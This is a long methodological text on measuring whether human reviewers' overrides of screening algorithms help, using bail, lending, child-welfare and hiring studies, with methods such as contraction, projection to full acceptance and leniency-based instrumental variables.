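The researchers compared judges who worked in the same courthouse at similar times, so that their defendants would be comparable. They divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released about 83% of defendants, and an algorithm ranked these released defendants by their risk of missing court. The researchers then asked what would have happened if the stricter groups had chosen their extra detentions from the highest-risk defendants on this list.

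| Group of judges | Extra defendants detained, compared with the most lenient group | Reduction in missed court dates | Reduction if the algorithm chose the same number | Extra detentions the algorithm would need to match the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Third | 9.6 points | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 points |
| Fourth | 13.5 points | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 points |
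| Strictest | 22.3 points | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 points |

In every group, the algorithm could have matched the judges' results with about half as many extra detentions. The stricter judges detained many people whom the algorithm ranked as fairly safe, and similar people mostly turned up to court when a more lenient judge released them. The stricter judges were evidently not just detaining the next-riskiest people on the same ranking.

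This is good evidence that the algorithm could have improved on the stricter judges' extra detentions. It is weaker evidence about overrides in the usual sense, because the researchers built the algorithm afterwards and the judges never saw its predictions. A judge who knew the score might have concentrated on finding facts it left out, or she might have ignored the score.

The study is better known for a simulation in which the algorithm makes all the decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that this could reduce crime (which here mainly means missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These estimates require stronger assumptions than the table does. The simulated algorithm releases some people whom judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from released defendants with similar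 records. If judges detained those people because of something not in the records, the true gains would be smaller.

### Finding a lenient enough reviewer

Contraction can only simulate standards stricter than the reviewer's own. If a lender's most lenient officer accepts 60% of applicants, estimating how a model would perform at a 70% acceptance rate requires extrapolating beyond the outcomes of her loans.

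This problem is less serious in bail, where judges release most defendants, than in hiring. If the most lenient recruiter accepts 10 out of every 100 candidates, contraction can test only whether the model would choose well among those 10, not whether it would have found better people among the other 90. Employers often buy a model to find those people.

The lenient reviewer also needs a lot of cases. Suppose A had reviewed only 50 applications and accepted 45. Contracting her loans to B's acceptance rate would leave 35, and at the default rate in the example, one or two of those would default. There is also a good chance that a reviewer with so few cases only looks lenient.

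The analyst can pool several reviewers, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, but this lowers the highest acceptance rate that contraction can reach. If A's colleague accepts 80% of an equal number of applicants, pooling the two doubles the number of files but lowers the limit from 90% to 85%. A lender with a few unusually lenient officers must therefore choose between a more precise comparison and one that covers a larger share of applicants.

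### Applicants whom every reviewer rejects

Assigning applicants to reviewers by rota provides missing outcomes only where reviewers disagree. If every loan officer turns down people with a recent bankruptcy, hiring more officers with the same habits won't show whether those people would have repaid.

Statisticians call the condition that fails here positivity or overlap. It requires P(D = 1 | X) > 0 for every X. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* needs a strict version to get exact answers instead of bounds.

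Officers may also all reject an applicant because of something that isn't in the file. Suppose some applicants bring obviously forged payslips. The model gives them good scores because it uses only the income they claim, but every officer spots the forgery and rejects them. These may be the officers' most useful harsh overrides, but contraction doesn't count them in the officers' favour. A has already removed the forgers from the pool the model is tested on, which helps keep the model's contracted default rate low.

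De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the reviewers' agreement as evidence about outcomes. The analyst first models the reviewers' decisions. If the model gives an applicant almost no chance of acceptance, the analyst records the outcome that the reviewers evidently expected, which in lending would be default. The analyst then combines these cases with the real outcomes and, if necessary, reweights the accepted applicants to represent the remaining rejected ones.

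The researchers tested the idea on data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within 730 days, which the county knew only for the reports it investigated. The data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014, with more than 800 variables for each report. The researchers used the first report about each child, and filled in an outcome of no placement wherever the predicted chance of investigation was below 5%.

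On the real data, this made no difference to overall accuracy. Few reports had such a low chance of investigation, and the original model already gave those a fairly low risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues then created a partly artificial version of the data in which workers correctly screened out every report whose predicted chance of investigation was 90% or less. A model trained only on investigated reports now did badly on the ones that workers had confidently screened out. Testing it on investigated reports didn't reveal the problem, but adding the workers' confident decisions to the training data largely fixed it.

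*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) develops a related method that combines outcomes with experts' decisions. In simulations where outcomes were available only for investigated cases, the method performed best in every scenario except the one the paper identifies as its failure mode.

These methods may produce better screening models, but they can't show whether overrides help. If the analyst records every unanimously rejected applicant as a defaulter, every harsh override in that group counts as a success by assumption. Filling in the outcomes with the model's own predictions creates the opposite problem, because it assumes the model was right. Agreement between reviewers is good evidence when they are all reacting to a forged payslip, but they may instead share a prejudice against people from one neighborhood. De-Arteaga and colleagues left shared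 misconceptions and biases for later work.

Their method also doesn't correct for private information that makes reviewers disagree. If officers accept some people and reject others who have the same file, the predicted chance of acceptance isn't close to zero, so the analyst doesn't fill in those outcomes.

### Modelling all the reviewers together

Contraction takes its evidence about the model from the most lenient reviewer's loans and ignores most of the others. A causal model can use every reviewer's cases. It has one equation for decisions and another for defaults, much like the selection models in the previous section:

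P(D = 1) = logistic(αⱼ − γX − δZ)

P(Y\* = 1) = logistic(a + βX + θZ)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. X is the risk shown in the file, and Z is the risk that the reviewer can see but the analyst can't. Each reviewer j has their own leniency, αⱼ, but reviewers don't differ in how much weight they give X or Z.

The analyst fits both equations to all the decisions and known outcomes. The model then estimates each rejected applicant's hidden risk from the file and from which reviewer rejected them. Among applicants with similar files, those rejected by a lenient reviewer are riskier on average than those rejected by a strict one. Suppose reviewers A and B see applicants with identical files whose hidden risk follows a bell curve, and both rank them perfectly by that risk. A rejects the riskiest 10% and B the riskiest 30%. The average hidden risk is 1.75 standard deviations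 above the mean for the people A rejects and 1.16 for those B rejects, so the model predicts a higher default rate for the people A rejects.

These predictions fill in outcomes only where the screening model would accept someone whom the reviewer rejected. Elsewhere, the analyst uses real outcomes. In the example, the predictions would estimate outcomes for the 60 people with good scores whom A turned down, so the lender could compare B with the model working alone.

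Because the method uses every reviewer's cases, its estimates should be steadier than contraction's when no single lenient reviewer has a large caseload. It can also produce estimates at acceptance rates above A's, but there are no loans at those rates to check them against. They depend on the assumptions that there is a single hidden risk with the specified distribution and that reviewers differ only in leniency. The second assumption fails if A is better than B at spotting forged payslips, because they would then weigh the same warning sign differently.

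The analyst also has to choose the sign of Z, because reversing it along with the signs of δ and θ gives an identical model. Fixing the sign of either δ or θ would solve that. Requiring both to be positive also assumes that the hidden factor that makes reviewers reject people makes those people more likely to default. The analyst could then find that the reviewers' private information was useless, but not that it was misleading. To test whether hunches do harm, the analyst has to let θ be negative.

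*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers* takes a more cautious approach. It uses the reviewer's identity as an instrument (another name for an excluded variable). It shows when the differences between reviewers are enough to determine a model's error rate exactly, and derives the tightest possible bounds on that rate when they aren't.

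## Estimating every applicant's outcome from the most lenient reviewers

Contraction can't test a model on people whom even the most lenient reviewer turned down. Analysts can estimate the default rate among all applicants by measuring how default rates change between strict and lenient reviewers, then extending the trend to an imaginary reviewer who accepts everyone. Angelova and colleagues used this approach to measure how much bail judges gained or lost by overriding an algorithm.

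### Projecting to full acceptance

In the running example, the model would accept 700 of 1,000 applicants, and the reviewer accepted 640 of those 700. Suppose two stricter reviewers each receive 1,000 similar applicants. The table covers only the 700 applicants in each group whom the model would accept.

| Loan officer | Accepted, out of 700 | Acceptance rate | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
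| The reviewer | 640 | 91% | 32 | 5.0% |
| Second officer | 580 | 83% | 20 | 3.4% |
| Third officer | 520 | 74% | 10 | 1.9% |

The default rate rises by about 1.5 percentage points for every 60 extra people accepted. If the trend continues for one more step, an officer who accepted all 700 would have a default rate of about 6.5%, or 46 defaults. The model would accept those same 700 people, so 46 is also the estimate for the model. The reviewer had 41 defaults on her 700 loans, so her overrides prevented about 5.

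No officer accepted all 700, so the last step is a guess based on the earlier ones. If that step added 0.9 points instead of 1.5, the reviewer and the model would tie.

A little algebra shows when a straight line gives the right answer. Among the applicants whom the model would accept, let R be an officer's acceptance rate, M the default rate of the people she accepts, and N the rate at which the people she rejects would have defaulted. Let μ be the default rate if everyone got a loan. Then μ = RM + (1 − R)N, which rearranges to

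M = μ − (1 − R)(N − M)

If officers receive similar applicants, μ is the same for all of them, and M equals μ when R reaches 1. A straight line extended to R = 1 gives μ if the gap N − M is the same, on average, for strict and lenient officers. The slope of the line then equals that gap. In the example, the slope implies that rejected applicants are about 18 points riskier than accepted ones.

The method allows officers to differ in skill and doesn't need monotonicity, so a strict officer can accept someone a lenient one would reject.

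Econometricians call this kind of projection "identification at infinity." Hull (2018), in *Estimating Hospital Quality with Quasi-experimental Data*, developed a related method to compare US hospitals by their patients' death rates. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, applied the idea to New York City judges. They imagined a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, so that the average risk of the defendants released is close to the average for all defendants. No such judge existed, so they projected from the most lenient real judges. They estimated that 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap between the release rates of white and Black defendants came from judges treating people with the same risk differently.

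### Bail judges and their algorithm

Bail has the same missing-outcome problem as lending and hiring, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have missed court or been arrested again if released.

The study by Angelova and colleagues covers a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, prior arrests and pending charges. It recommends detention in about 16% of cases, those with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges see the scores, the recommendation and the factors behind them. They also see information that the algorithm doesn't use, including a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant is homeless, and any warnings from a pretrial services officer.

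The data contain 37,855 cases and 62 judges, who work in rotating shifts around the clock. Among people arrested at similar times, recorded features were only weakly related to which judge took the case. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct.

Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Overall, they overrode 18% of recommendations.

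### Reading off the algorithm's misconduct rate

The algorithm's cut-off would release 84.5% of defendants. To estimate what share of them would commit misconduct, the researchers took only the defendants who scored at or below the cut-off. For each judge, they plotted the misconduct rate among the people she released against the share she released, then drew a straight line through the 62 points. The line reached 13.8% at full release.

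They repeated this for eight other cut-offs and joined the results to get a misconduct rate for the algorithm at any release rate from 69% to 100%. The last column below comes from a local linear fit, which lets the slope vary along the range.

| Share the algorithm would release | Misconduct rate, straight line | Misconduct rate, local linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% | 12.1% |
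| 84.5% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| 92.1% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| 100% | 14.7% | 13.5% |

We can then compare each judge's actual misconduct rate with the algorithm's rate at the same release rate. A judge who released 80% of her defendants did worse than the algorithm if more than about 13% of them committed misconduct.

On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, with a margin of error of about one point. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than releasing people at random. Random release has an expected misconduct rate of 14.7% however many people are released, because a random group has the same average risk as everyone. The 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* includes the 90% figure and the finding that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The more detailed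 figures are from the 2023 working paper.

The city's algorithm was simple, so a better one might have beaten even more judges. A machine learning model that the researchers built from the same inputs reduced misconduct by another 0.4 points on average and outperformed an estimated 95% of judges.

### Separating skill from luck

The average judge had about 600 cases, few enough for luck to affect her results. In the raw estimates, 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues treat each estimate as the judge's true difference from the algorithm plus random noise, and assume that the true differences follow a bell curve. They then calculate the probability that each judge is truly worse, and average these probabilities to estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm.

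Removing noise makes the judges look worse because noise spreads the estimates out and pushes some judges who are worse than the algorithm onto the better side of zero. Suppose the true differences average 2.4 points with a standard deviation of 1.9, so that about 90% of judges are truly worse than the algorithm. With added noise that has a standard deviation of 2.9, only about 76% would appear worse.

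The 90% estimate has a standard error of 6.1 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 100%. It therefore doesn't rule out that no judge beat the algorithm. A correction that doesn't assume a bell curve gave 92%.

Differences between judges persisted. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the earlier half was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half. This is good evidence that some judges are better than others, but it doesn't show that the best judges are better than the algorithm.

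### Would the detained defendants have behaved so well?

We can test the projection by calculating the misconduct rate it implies for detained defendants. If 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct, and 15.9% of the 83% who were released did, then only about 9% of those detained would have. This would mean that judges detained people who were much safer than those they released.

One can do the same arithmetic separately for each combination of recommendation and decision. The results are rough because they mix raw averages with estimates that adjust for judges' shifts.

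| Recommendation and decision | Defendants | Average prior arrests | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, and the judge released | 28,208 | 7.0 | 14% (observed) |
| Detain, but the judge released (lenient override) | 3,142 | 17.9 | 29% (observed) |
| Release, but the judge detained (harsh override) | 3,784 | 12.9 | about 9% (implied) |
| Detain, and the judge detained | 2,721 | 19.9 | about 9% (implied) |

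The last row is hard to believe. These people had the longest criminal records, and the algorithm recommended detaining them and the judge agreed. Yet the projection implies that they would have offended less than a third as often as the other high-risk defendants, whom judges released. The figure for harsh overrides is also surprisingly low. People in that group had nearly twice as many prior arrests as the low-risk defendants whom judges released, and 52% of them were on probation or parole, compared with 18%. If judges had ignored risk completely, the rates in both groups would have been similar. A rate of 9% would mean that judges tended to detain the low-risk defendants who were less likely to offend.

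Chance could explain much of this. The overall rate of 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and because detained defendants are only about a sixth of the total, a small error in that rate produces a large error in the estimate for them. At the top of the margin of error, about 20% of detained defendants would have committed misconduct. The slope of the line across all cases is also uncertain, at −0.05 with a standard error of 0.08. If the true slope were zero, detained and released defendants would be equally risky.

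A straight line could also be the wrong shape. Suppose 16% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. Strict judges release 70% of defendants and choose no better than chance, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is 16%. Lenient judges release 90% and detain only clearly dangerous people. The people they detain are 10 percentage points riskier than the people they release, so the rate among those released is 15%. A line through these two points falls to 14.5% at full release, although the true rate is 16%. The algorithm would then look better than it is, and the judges would look worse.

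Angelova and colleagues found that more skilled judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, which is some evidence against this explanation. But they measured skill using the projected rates, so the evidence depends on the line.

The local linear fit gives an even less plausible estimate. It puts the overall misconduct rate at 13.5%, which implies that only about 2% of detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Both methods favor the algorithm, but this estimate raises the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to 98%.

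A more reassuring check projects only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, then uses worst-case bounds for anyone that judge would have detained. This puts the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between 87% and 90%, compared with 0% to 98% for worst-case bounds alone. The range is much narrower because at the lower cut-offs there was generally a judge who released everyone, which left few unknown outcomes. The check relies less on projection, but it still uses the line to estimate the most lenient judge's misconduct rate.

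### How wrong the projection would have to be

The main finding holds even if the projection is fairly far off. For the judges as a group to match the algorithm, at least 27% of the people in the harsh overrides would have had to commit misconduct. That is about 1.9 times the rate among the low-risk defendants whom judges released, and almost as high as the rate in the lenient overrides. Judges would need very good private information to pick out such a risky group from people with fairly low scores. If the true rate was 15% or 20%, the projection would be badly off, but the judges would still have done worse than the algorithm on average.

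The claim about random release has much weaker support. A judge does worse than random release only if the people she detained would have offended less often than the people she released. That depends on whether the line slopes up or down, and the data are barely enough to tell which.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
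| Local linear fit | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| Defendants charged with felonies | 78% | 14% |
| Defendants not charged with felonies | 81% | 80% |

Across these and the study's other checks, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 74% to 98%, and the share who did worse than random ranges from 14% to 92%. We can reasonably conclude that most of these judges would have had less misconduct if they had followed the algorithm at their own release rates, but not that most could have done better by deciding at random.

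The random-release result also implies, as Angelova and colleagues point out, that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. The number of people committing misconduct would still rise, from about 5,000 to about 5,600, because detained defendants currently can't commit any.

### What else the judges might have wanted

Judges may care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis with different outcomes. 89% of judges did worse than the algorithm on new arrests, 94% on new arrests for violent crimes, and 91% when the researchers weighted each offense by its cost to society. This suggests that judges who did badly overall weren't simply concentrating on the most serious crimes.

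Racial fairness doesn't explain the result either. About a third of judges had a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants of the same risk than the algorithm did, and these judges also tended to be the more accurate ones.

Judges may also want to avoid blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge may end up in the news, but nobody can show that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before facing re-election. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Albright (2025) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%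 in marginal cases, perhaps because judges who follow a recommendation get less of the blame if something goes wrong.

In the main study, after judges heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The drop was mostly among people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and misconduct rates among those released didn't detectably fall. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. The judges could also have understood the risk correctly but become more worried about blame and their own reputations.

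The distinction matters when an organization decides how to respond to harsh overrides. Training or feedback might help reviewers who misjudge risk, but it won't help much with a loan officer whose manager criticizes her for every default and never notices the good customers she turns away.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues also compared 19 "high-skill" judges with 43 "low-skill" ones. The "high-skill" label is generous because it covers any judge whose estimated probability of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so a judge with an 80% chance of being worse would qualify. If only 10% of the 62 judges beat the algorithm, or about six, most of the high-skill group probably didn't. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), blurs this distinction by describing the comparison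 as one between the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm and the 90% who didn't.

The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the items it used. The researchers predicted each group's decisions from those items alone and estimated how the predicted decisions would have turned out. The misconduct rate under the high-skill judges' actual decisions was 1.7 points lower than under their predicted decisions, while the rate under the low-skill judges' actual decisions was about 2.8 points higher. This suggests that private information helped some judges and misled others. But the researchers used the same cases to sort the judges into groups, so some judges may have been placed in the high-skill group through luck, which would also make their private information look useful.

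Other evidence depends less directly on outcomes. Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address, which didn't predict misconduct particularly well. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on demographic factors such as race. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, although this estimate is imprecise because it is based on 62 judges.

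High-skill judges also set different conditions for release. At the same risk score, they were 13 percentage points more likely to require supervision and 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while low-skill judges more often demanded money. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' advantage came from these conditions rather than from choosing the right people to release. The conditions would also distort the projected line if lenient judges used them more often than strict ones.

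### Applying the method to lenders and employers

Angelova and colleagues suggest using their test in hiring, lending and medical testing, wherever cases go to decision-makers quasi-randomly and the goal is known and well measured. Whether it would work at a given lender depends partly on how many applicants its loan officers accept.

The bail judges released 83% of defendants, but LendingClub made loans to only about one in seven applicants in 2012. The projection can still work at low acceptance rates, because it only has to reach full acceptance among people whom the model would accept at the reviewer's acceptance rate. If loan officers mostly follow the model, some will accept nearly everyone in that group, and the line won't have to extend far. In hiring, the gap is likely to be wider. Suppose a company hires 10 of every 100 candidates, and even its most lenient recruiter hires only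 5 of the model's top 10. The analyst would then have to project from 50% to 100%, and a slight curve in the line could reverse the result.

The method also needs many reviewers with large caseloads. Even with 62 judges and nearly 38,000 cases, the margin of error for the overall misconduct rate was plus or minus two percentage points. In the running example, two points would be 14 defaults out of 700, almost three times the reviewer's estimated advantage of 5.

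A lender also has to choose the outcome carefully, because a loan's profit depends on its size and interest rate as well as on whether the borrower defaults. Arnold and colleagues note that US banking regulators accept cost and profitability as legitimate reasons for lending decisions. The algebra works for any average, so an analyst could plot average profit per loan against acceptance rates instead. Restricting the comparison to a standard loan with centralized collections would make the projection more credible, because officers could then do little to influence repayment after the decision.

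Even if the method transfers to lending, the 90% figure doesn't. Judges in the study generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, and hearings usually took less than five minutes. A loan officer who phones an employer or visits a business has a better chance of learning something that isn't in the model's data. But she may also have goals, such as meeting a sales target, that make her overrides worse for the lender. The bail results can't show which effect is larger.

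Some researchers have nevertheless applied the findings to credit. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether UK lenders should hide a model's uncertain predictions from loan officers or show them with a warning. Its section on consumer credit says that most "lender overrides" are no better than random or favor groups that are already advantaged. The only source it cites for this claim is the 2023 working paper on bail judges.

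That bail study has no data on lenders, and it estimates the share of judges whose decisions were no better than random, not the share of overrides. Sargeant and colleagues use the claim to argue that loan officers can't be expected to correct a model's mistakes about under-represented applicants. They may be right, but the study doesn't test this, and the comparison with random decisions is its least stable result.

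## Estimating the quality of applicants on the margin

Projecting to full acceptance requires a guess about people whom every reviewer turned down. An analyst can avoid that guess by studying only marginal applicants, whom a lenient reviewer would accept and a stricter one would reject. The lenient reviewer's borrowers include these people, so the lender has their repayment records. It can't tell which borrowers they are, but it can work out their default rate as a group.

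### The ratio

Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 similar applicants. The stricter officer accepts 700, of whom 42 default. The lenient officer accepts 800, of whom 56 default. Moving from the first officer to the second therefore raises the acceptance rate from 70% to 80% and defaults per applicant from 4.2% to 5.6%. If the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would accept, plus 100 more, those 100 people account for the 14 extra defaults:

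(5.6% − 4.2%) / (80% − 70%) = 14%

The marginal applicants defaulted more than twice as often as the strict officer's borrowers, even though the extra lending raised the default rate per loan only from 6% to 7%.

Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate, with the reviewer's leniency as the instrument. Like other comparisons of reviewers, it requires that the reviewers receive similar applicants and affect repayment only through their decisions to accept or reject.

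Estimating the ratio precisely takes a lot of data because it divides a small difference in defaults by a small difference in acceptance rates. With 1,000 applicants per officer, the margin of error around the 14% is about 19 percentage points. With 10,000 per officer, it is about 6 points.

With many reviewers, the usual estimate is a weighted average of the ratios for every pair of reviewers. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) show in *Leniency Designs* that each pair's weight depends on the square of the gap in leniency. If all reviewers have equal caseloads, a pair whose acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points gets four times the weight of a pair whose rates differ by 10.

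### Marginal applicants and overrides

The 14% applies only to the 100 of every 1,000 applicants whom one officer accepts and the other rejects, not to the 700 whom both accept or the 200 whom both reject. Those 200 may well be riskier than the marginal applicants, but the ratio doesn't measure their risk.

Unlike Δ, the ratio can help a lender decide how many people to accept. Of every 100 marginal loans, 86 were repaid and 14 defaulted, so the extra lending was worthwhile if a default cost less than about 6.1 times what a repaid loan earned.

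The ratio does not account for the screening model's recommendation, so to judge overrides the analyst must also calculate it separately for applicants above and below the model's cut-off. Suppose that 60 of the 100 marginal applicants have good scores, and 6 of them default (10%). The other 40 have poor scores, and 8 of them default (20%). The strict officer makes harsh overrides by rejecting applicants like the 60, and the lenient officer makes lenient overrides by approving applicants like the 40.

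The lender could then do better by using the score to decide close cases. If it applied the lenient officer's standards to people with good scores and the strict officer's standards to everyone else, it would make 760 loans per 1,000 applicants and have 48 defaults. Sending 60% of all files to the lenient officer and the rest to the strict one would also result in 760 loans, but with about 50 defaults.

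This still wouldn't show that the average override does harm. The strict officer may have made 100 harsh overrides, of which only 60 were marginal. Like contraction, the ratio leaves out the benefit of the other 40, even if those applicants had forged payslips that every officer would spot.

### When reviewers rank applicants differently

The calculation assumes monotonicity, meaning that the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict officer would accept. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to assuming all reviewers rank applicants in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for accepting them. Two officers might violate this assumption if one cares more about job tenure and the other about existing debts, or if one is better at judging risk.

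In every row of the table below, the strict officer accepts 700 people, of whom 42 default, and the lenient officer accepts 800. In the last three rows, the lenient officer rejects 50 of the people the strict officer accepted and accepts 150 whom the strict officer rejected.

| Lenient officer's judgment | Defaults among the people only the strict officer accepts | Defaults among the people only the lenient officer accepts | Ratio |
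|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking as the strict officer | No such people | 14 of 100 (14%) | 14% |
| Better | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 150 (10%) | 5% |
| Much better | 20 of 50 (40%) | 15 of 150 (10%) | −5% |
| Worse | 1 of 50 (2%) | 24 of 150 (16%) | 23% |

The ratio is wrong because it subtracts the defaults the lenient officer avoided from those she added. A default rate of −5% is impossible, so the analyst would know something had failed. The estimates of 5% and 23% are also wrong, but they look reasonable.

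Monotonicity, the assumption that reviewers rank applicants in the same order, is awkward in a study of overrides. People often defend human review on the grounds that a good reviewer notices things others miss, but such a reviewer will rank applicants differently from her colleagues. This is a reason to prefer projecting to full acceptance when reviewers vary in skill, as the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did.

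The best-known evidence on skill comes from medicine. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) estimates that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions when diagnosing pneumonia. A summary from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that the study covered more than 4 million potential cases and that skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed diagnoses.

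If all radiologists ranked patients in the same order, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would leave fewer sick people among the patients they cleared. *Selection with Skills*, an early abstract of Chan's research, reports instead that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also had a higher rate of disease among those they cleared. The lending equivalent would be an officer who rejects more applicants than her colleagues but still has a higher default rate among those she approves.

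According to Chan and colleagues, radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones diagnose more patients to be safe. Loan officers who are unsure of their judgment may likewise reject more people to avoid defaults. The lenient officers would then tend to be the better judges of risk, and the ratio would make marginal applicants look safer than they are. Chan and colleagues warn that ignoring differences in skill can produce highly misleading results in studies that use reviewers as instruments.

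Analysts can look for signs of this problem by comparing the default rates of officers who have the same acceptance rate. If the officers rank applicants identically, they accept the same kinds of people, so their default rates should match apart from chance. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) turns this idea into a formal test. A failed test doesn't necessarily mean that skill varies, since the officers may have received different applicants or treated borrowers differently after making the loans.

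Passing the test isn't conclusive either. In *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024) simulated judges who violated the assumptions, including some who differed in skill, and found that the earlier test could miss these violations unless the analyst chose a fairly strict setting. The simulated outcome had no upper or lower limit, so the problem is relevant to lenders that measure profit instead of default.

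### A weaker assumption and a better estimate

Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie showed that the usual estimate gives no applicant a negative weight if average monotonicity holds. This means that, for each applicant, the reviewers who would say yes are more lenient, on average, than those who would say no. The condition is weaker than requiring every pair of reviewers to agree on the ranking of applicants.

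Suppose four officers with equal caseloads accept 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of applicants. An applicant whom everyone but the 70% officer would accept violates ordinary monotonicity. But he satisfies the weaker version, because the three who would accept him have an average acceptance rate of about 77%, which is above 70%. An applicant whom only the two strictest officers would accept fails even the weaker version, because those two average 65% and the other two average 85%. With only two officers, the two versions are identical.

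Even when some applicants fail the condition, the error may be small if there are few of them or if their outcomes are similar to everyone else's. Researchers rarely see two reviewers decide the same case, but they can in some courts that use panels of judges. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2026 study of such panels by Henrik Sigstad, who found that judges often violated ordinary monotonicity, but not severely enough to bias the estimates much.

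A separate problem arises when many reviewers have small caseloads. An officer with 50 files who happens to get several unusually strong ones will look more lenient than she is, and her applicants will also default less than usual. Estimated leniency is then related to applicant quality, even though the lender assigned the files fairly. The standard method, two-stage least squares, therefore keeps part of the selection bias it was meant to remove. As a rule of thumb, if the F-statistic, the usual test statistic for differences in leniency, is about 5, roughly a fifth of the original bias remains.

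Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator, or UJIVE. It estimates how lenient each applicant's reviewer is compared with others who could have received the same file, leaving out the decision on that applicant.

They demonstrate the difference using 32,514 first patent applications by US startups. Companies that received a patent were 23.4 percentage points more likely to apply for another than companies that didn't, but part of this gap could exist because stronger companies submit better applications. Two-stage least squares, the standard method, put the effect of approval at 23.2 points with a standard error of 1.6. UJIVE put it at 17.3 points with a standard error of 5.5. The standard method gave almost the same estimate as the simple comparison and looked more than three times as precise as UJIVE.

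The manual also uses UJIVE to check that reviewers receive similar applicants and to describe the marginal applicants, for example by estimating what share own a home. An estimate below 0% or above 100% would be evidence against average monotonicity, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues expect this test to catch only gross violations.

Describing marginal applicants is especially useful for studying overrides, because the analyst can include the screening model's recommendation. In the example, 60% of marginal applicants had good scores. If nearly all had poor scores, the data would contain little evidence about harsh overrides.

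### Recruiters choosing whom to interview

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studies a large US company that received 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analytics between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters read the résumés and rejected 95% of applicants without an interview. About 10% of those interviewed joined the company. The outcome is whether an applicant would receive and accept a job offer if interviewed, so it is missing for everyone who was not interviewed.

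The recruiters made their decisions without a model, and Li and colleagues later built two screening models from the company's records. One, a standard model, picks the candidates with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other gives extra credit to unusual candidates so that the company can learn about them. The researchers trained both on applications from 2016 and 2017, tested them on later ones, and dealt with the missing outcomes in three ways.

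The researchers began with people the recruiters had interviewed. To compare the recruiters with the models, they created a score that predicted the recruiters' choices from recorded features. They then compared the top half of interviewed candidates on each score. The company hired 7.5% of those in the top half only on the recruiters' score and 16.7% of those in the top half only on the standard model's score. In the same comparison with the exploring model, it hired 6.3% of those in the top half only on the recruiters' score and 16.6% of those in the top half only on the model's.

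This comparison uses only real outcomes, but like any test on accepted applicants, it doesn't count the hopeless candidates they screened out in the recruiters' favor. The recruiters' score also leaves out anything they noticed that isn't in the data. The result is therefore good evidence that the models weighed the recorded features better than the recruiters did, but it can't show whether the recruiters had useful information that the data lacked.

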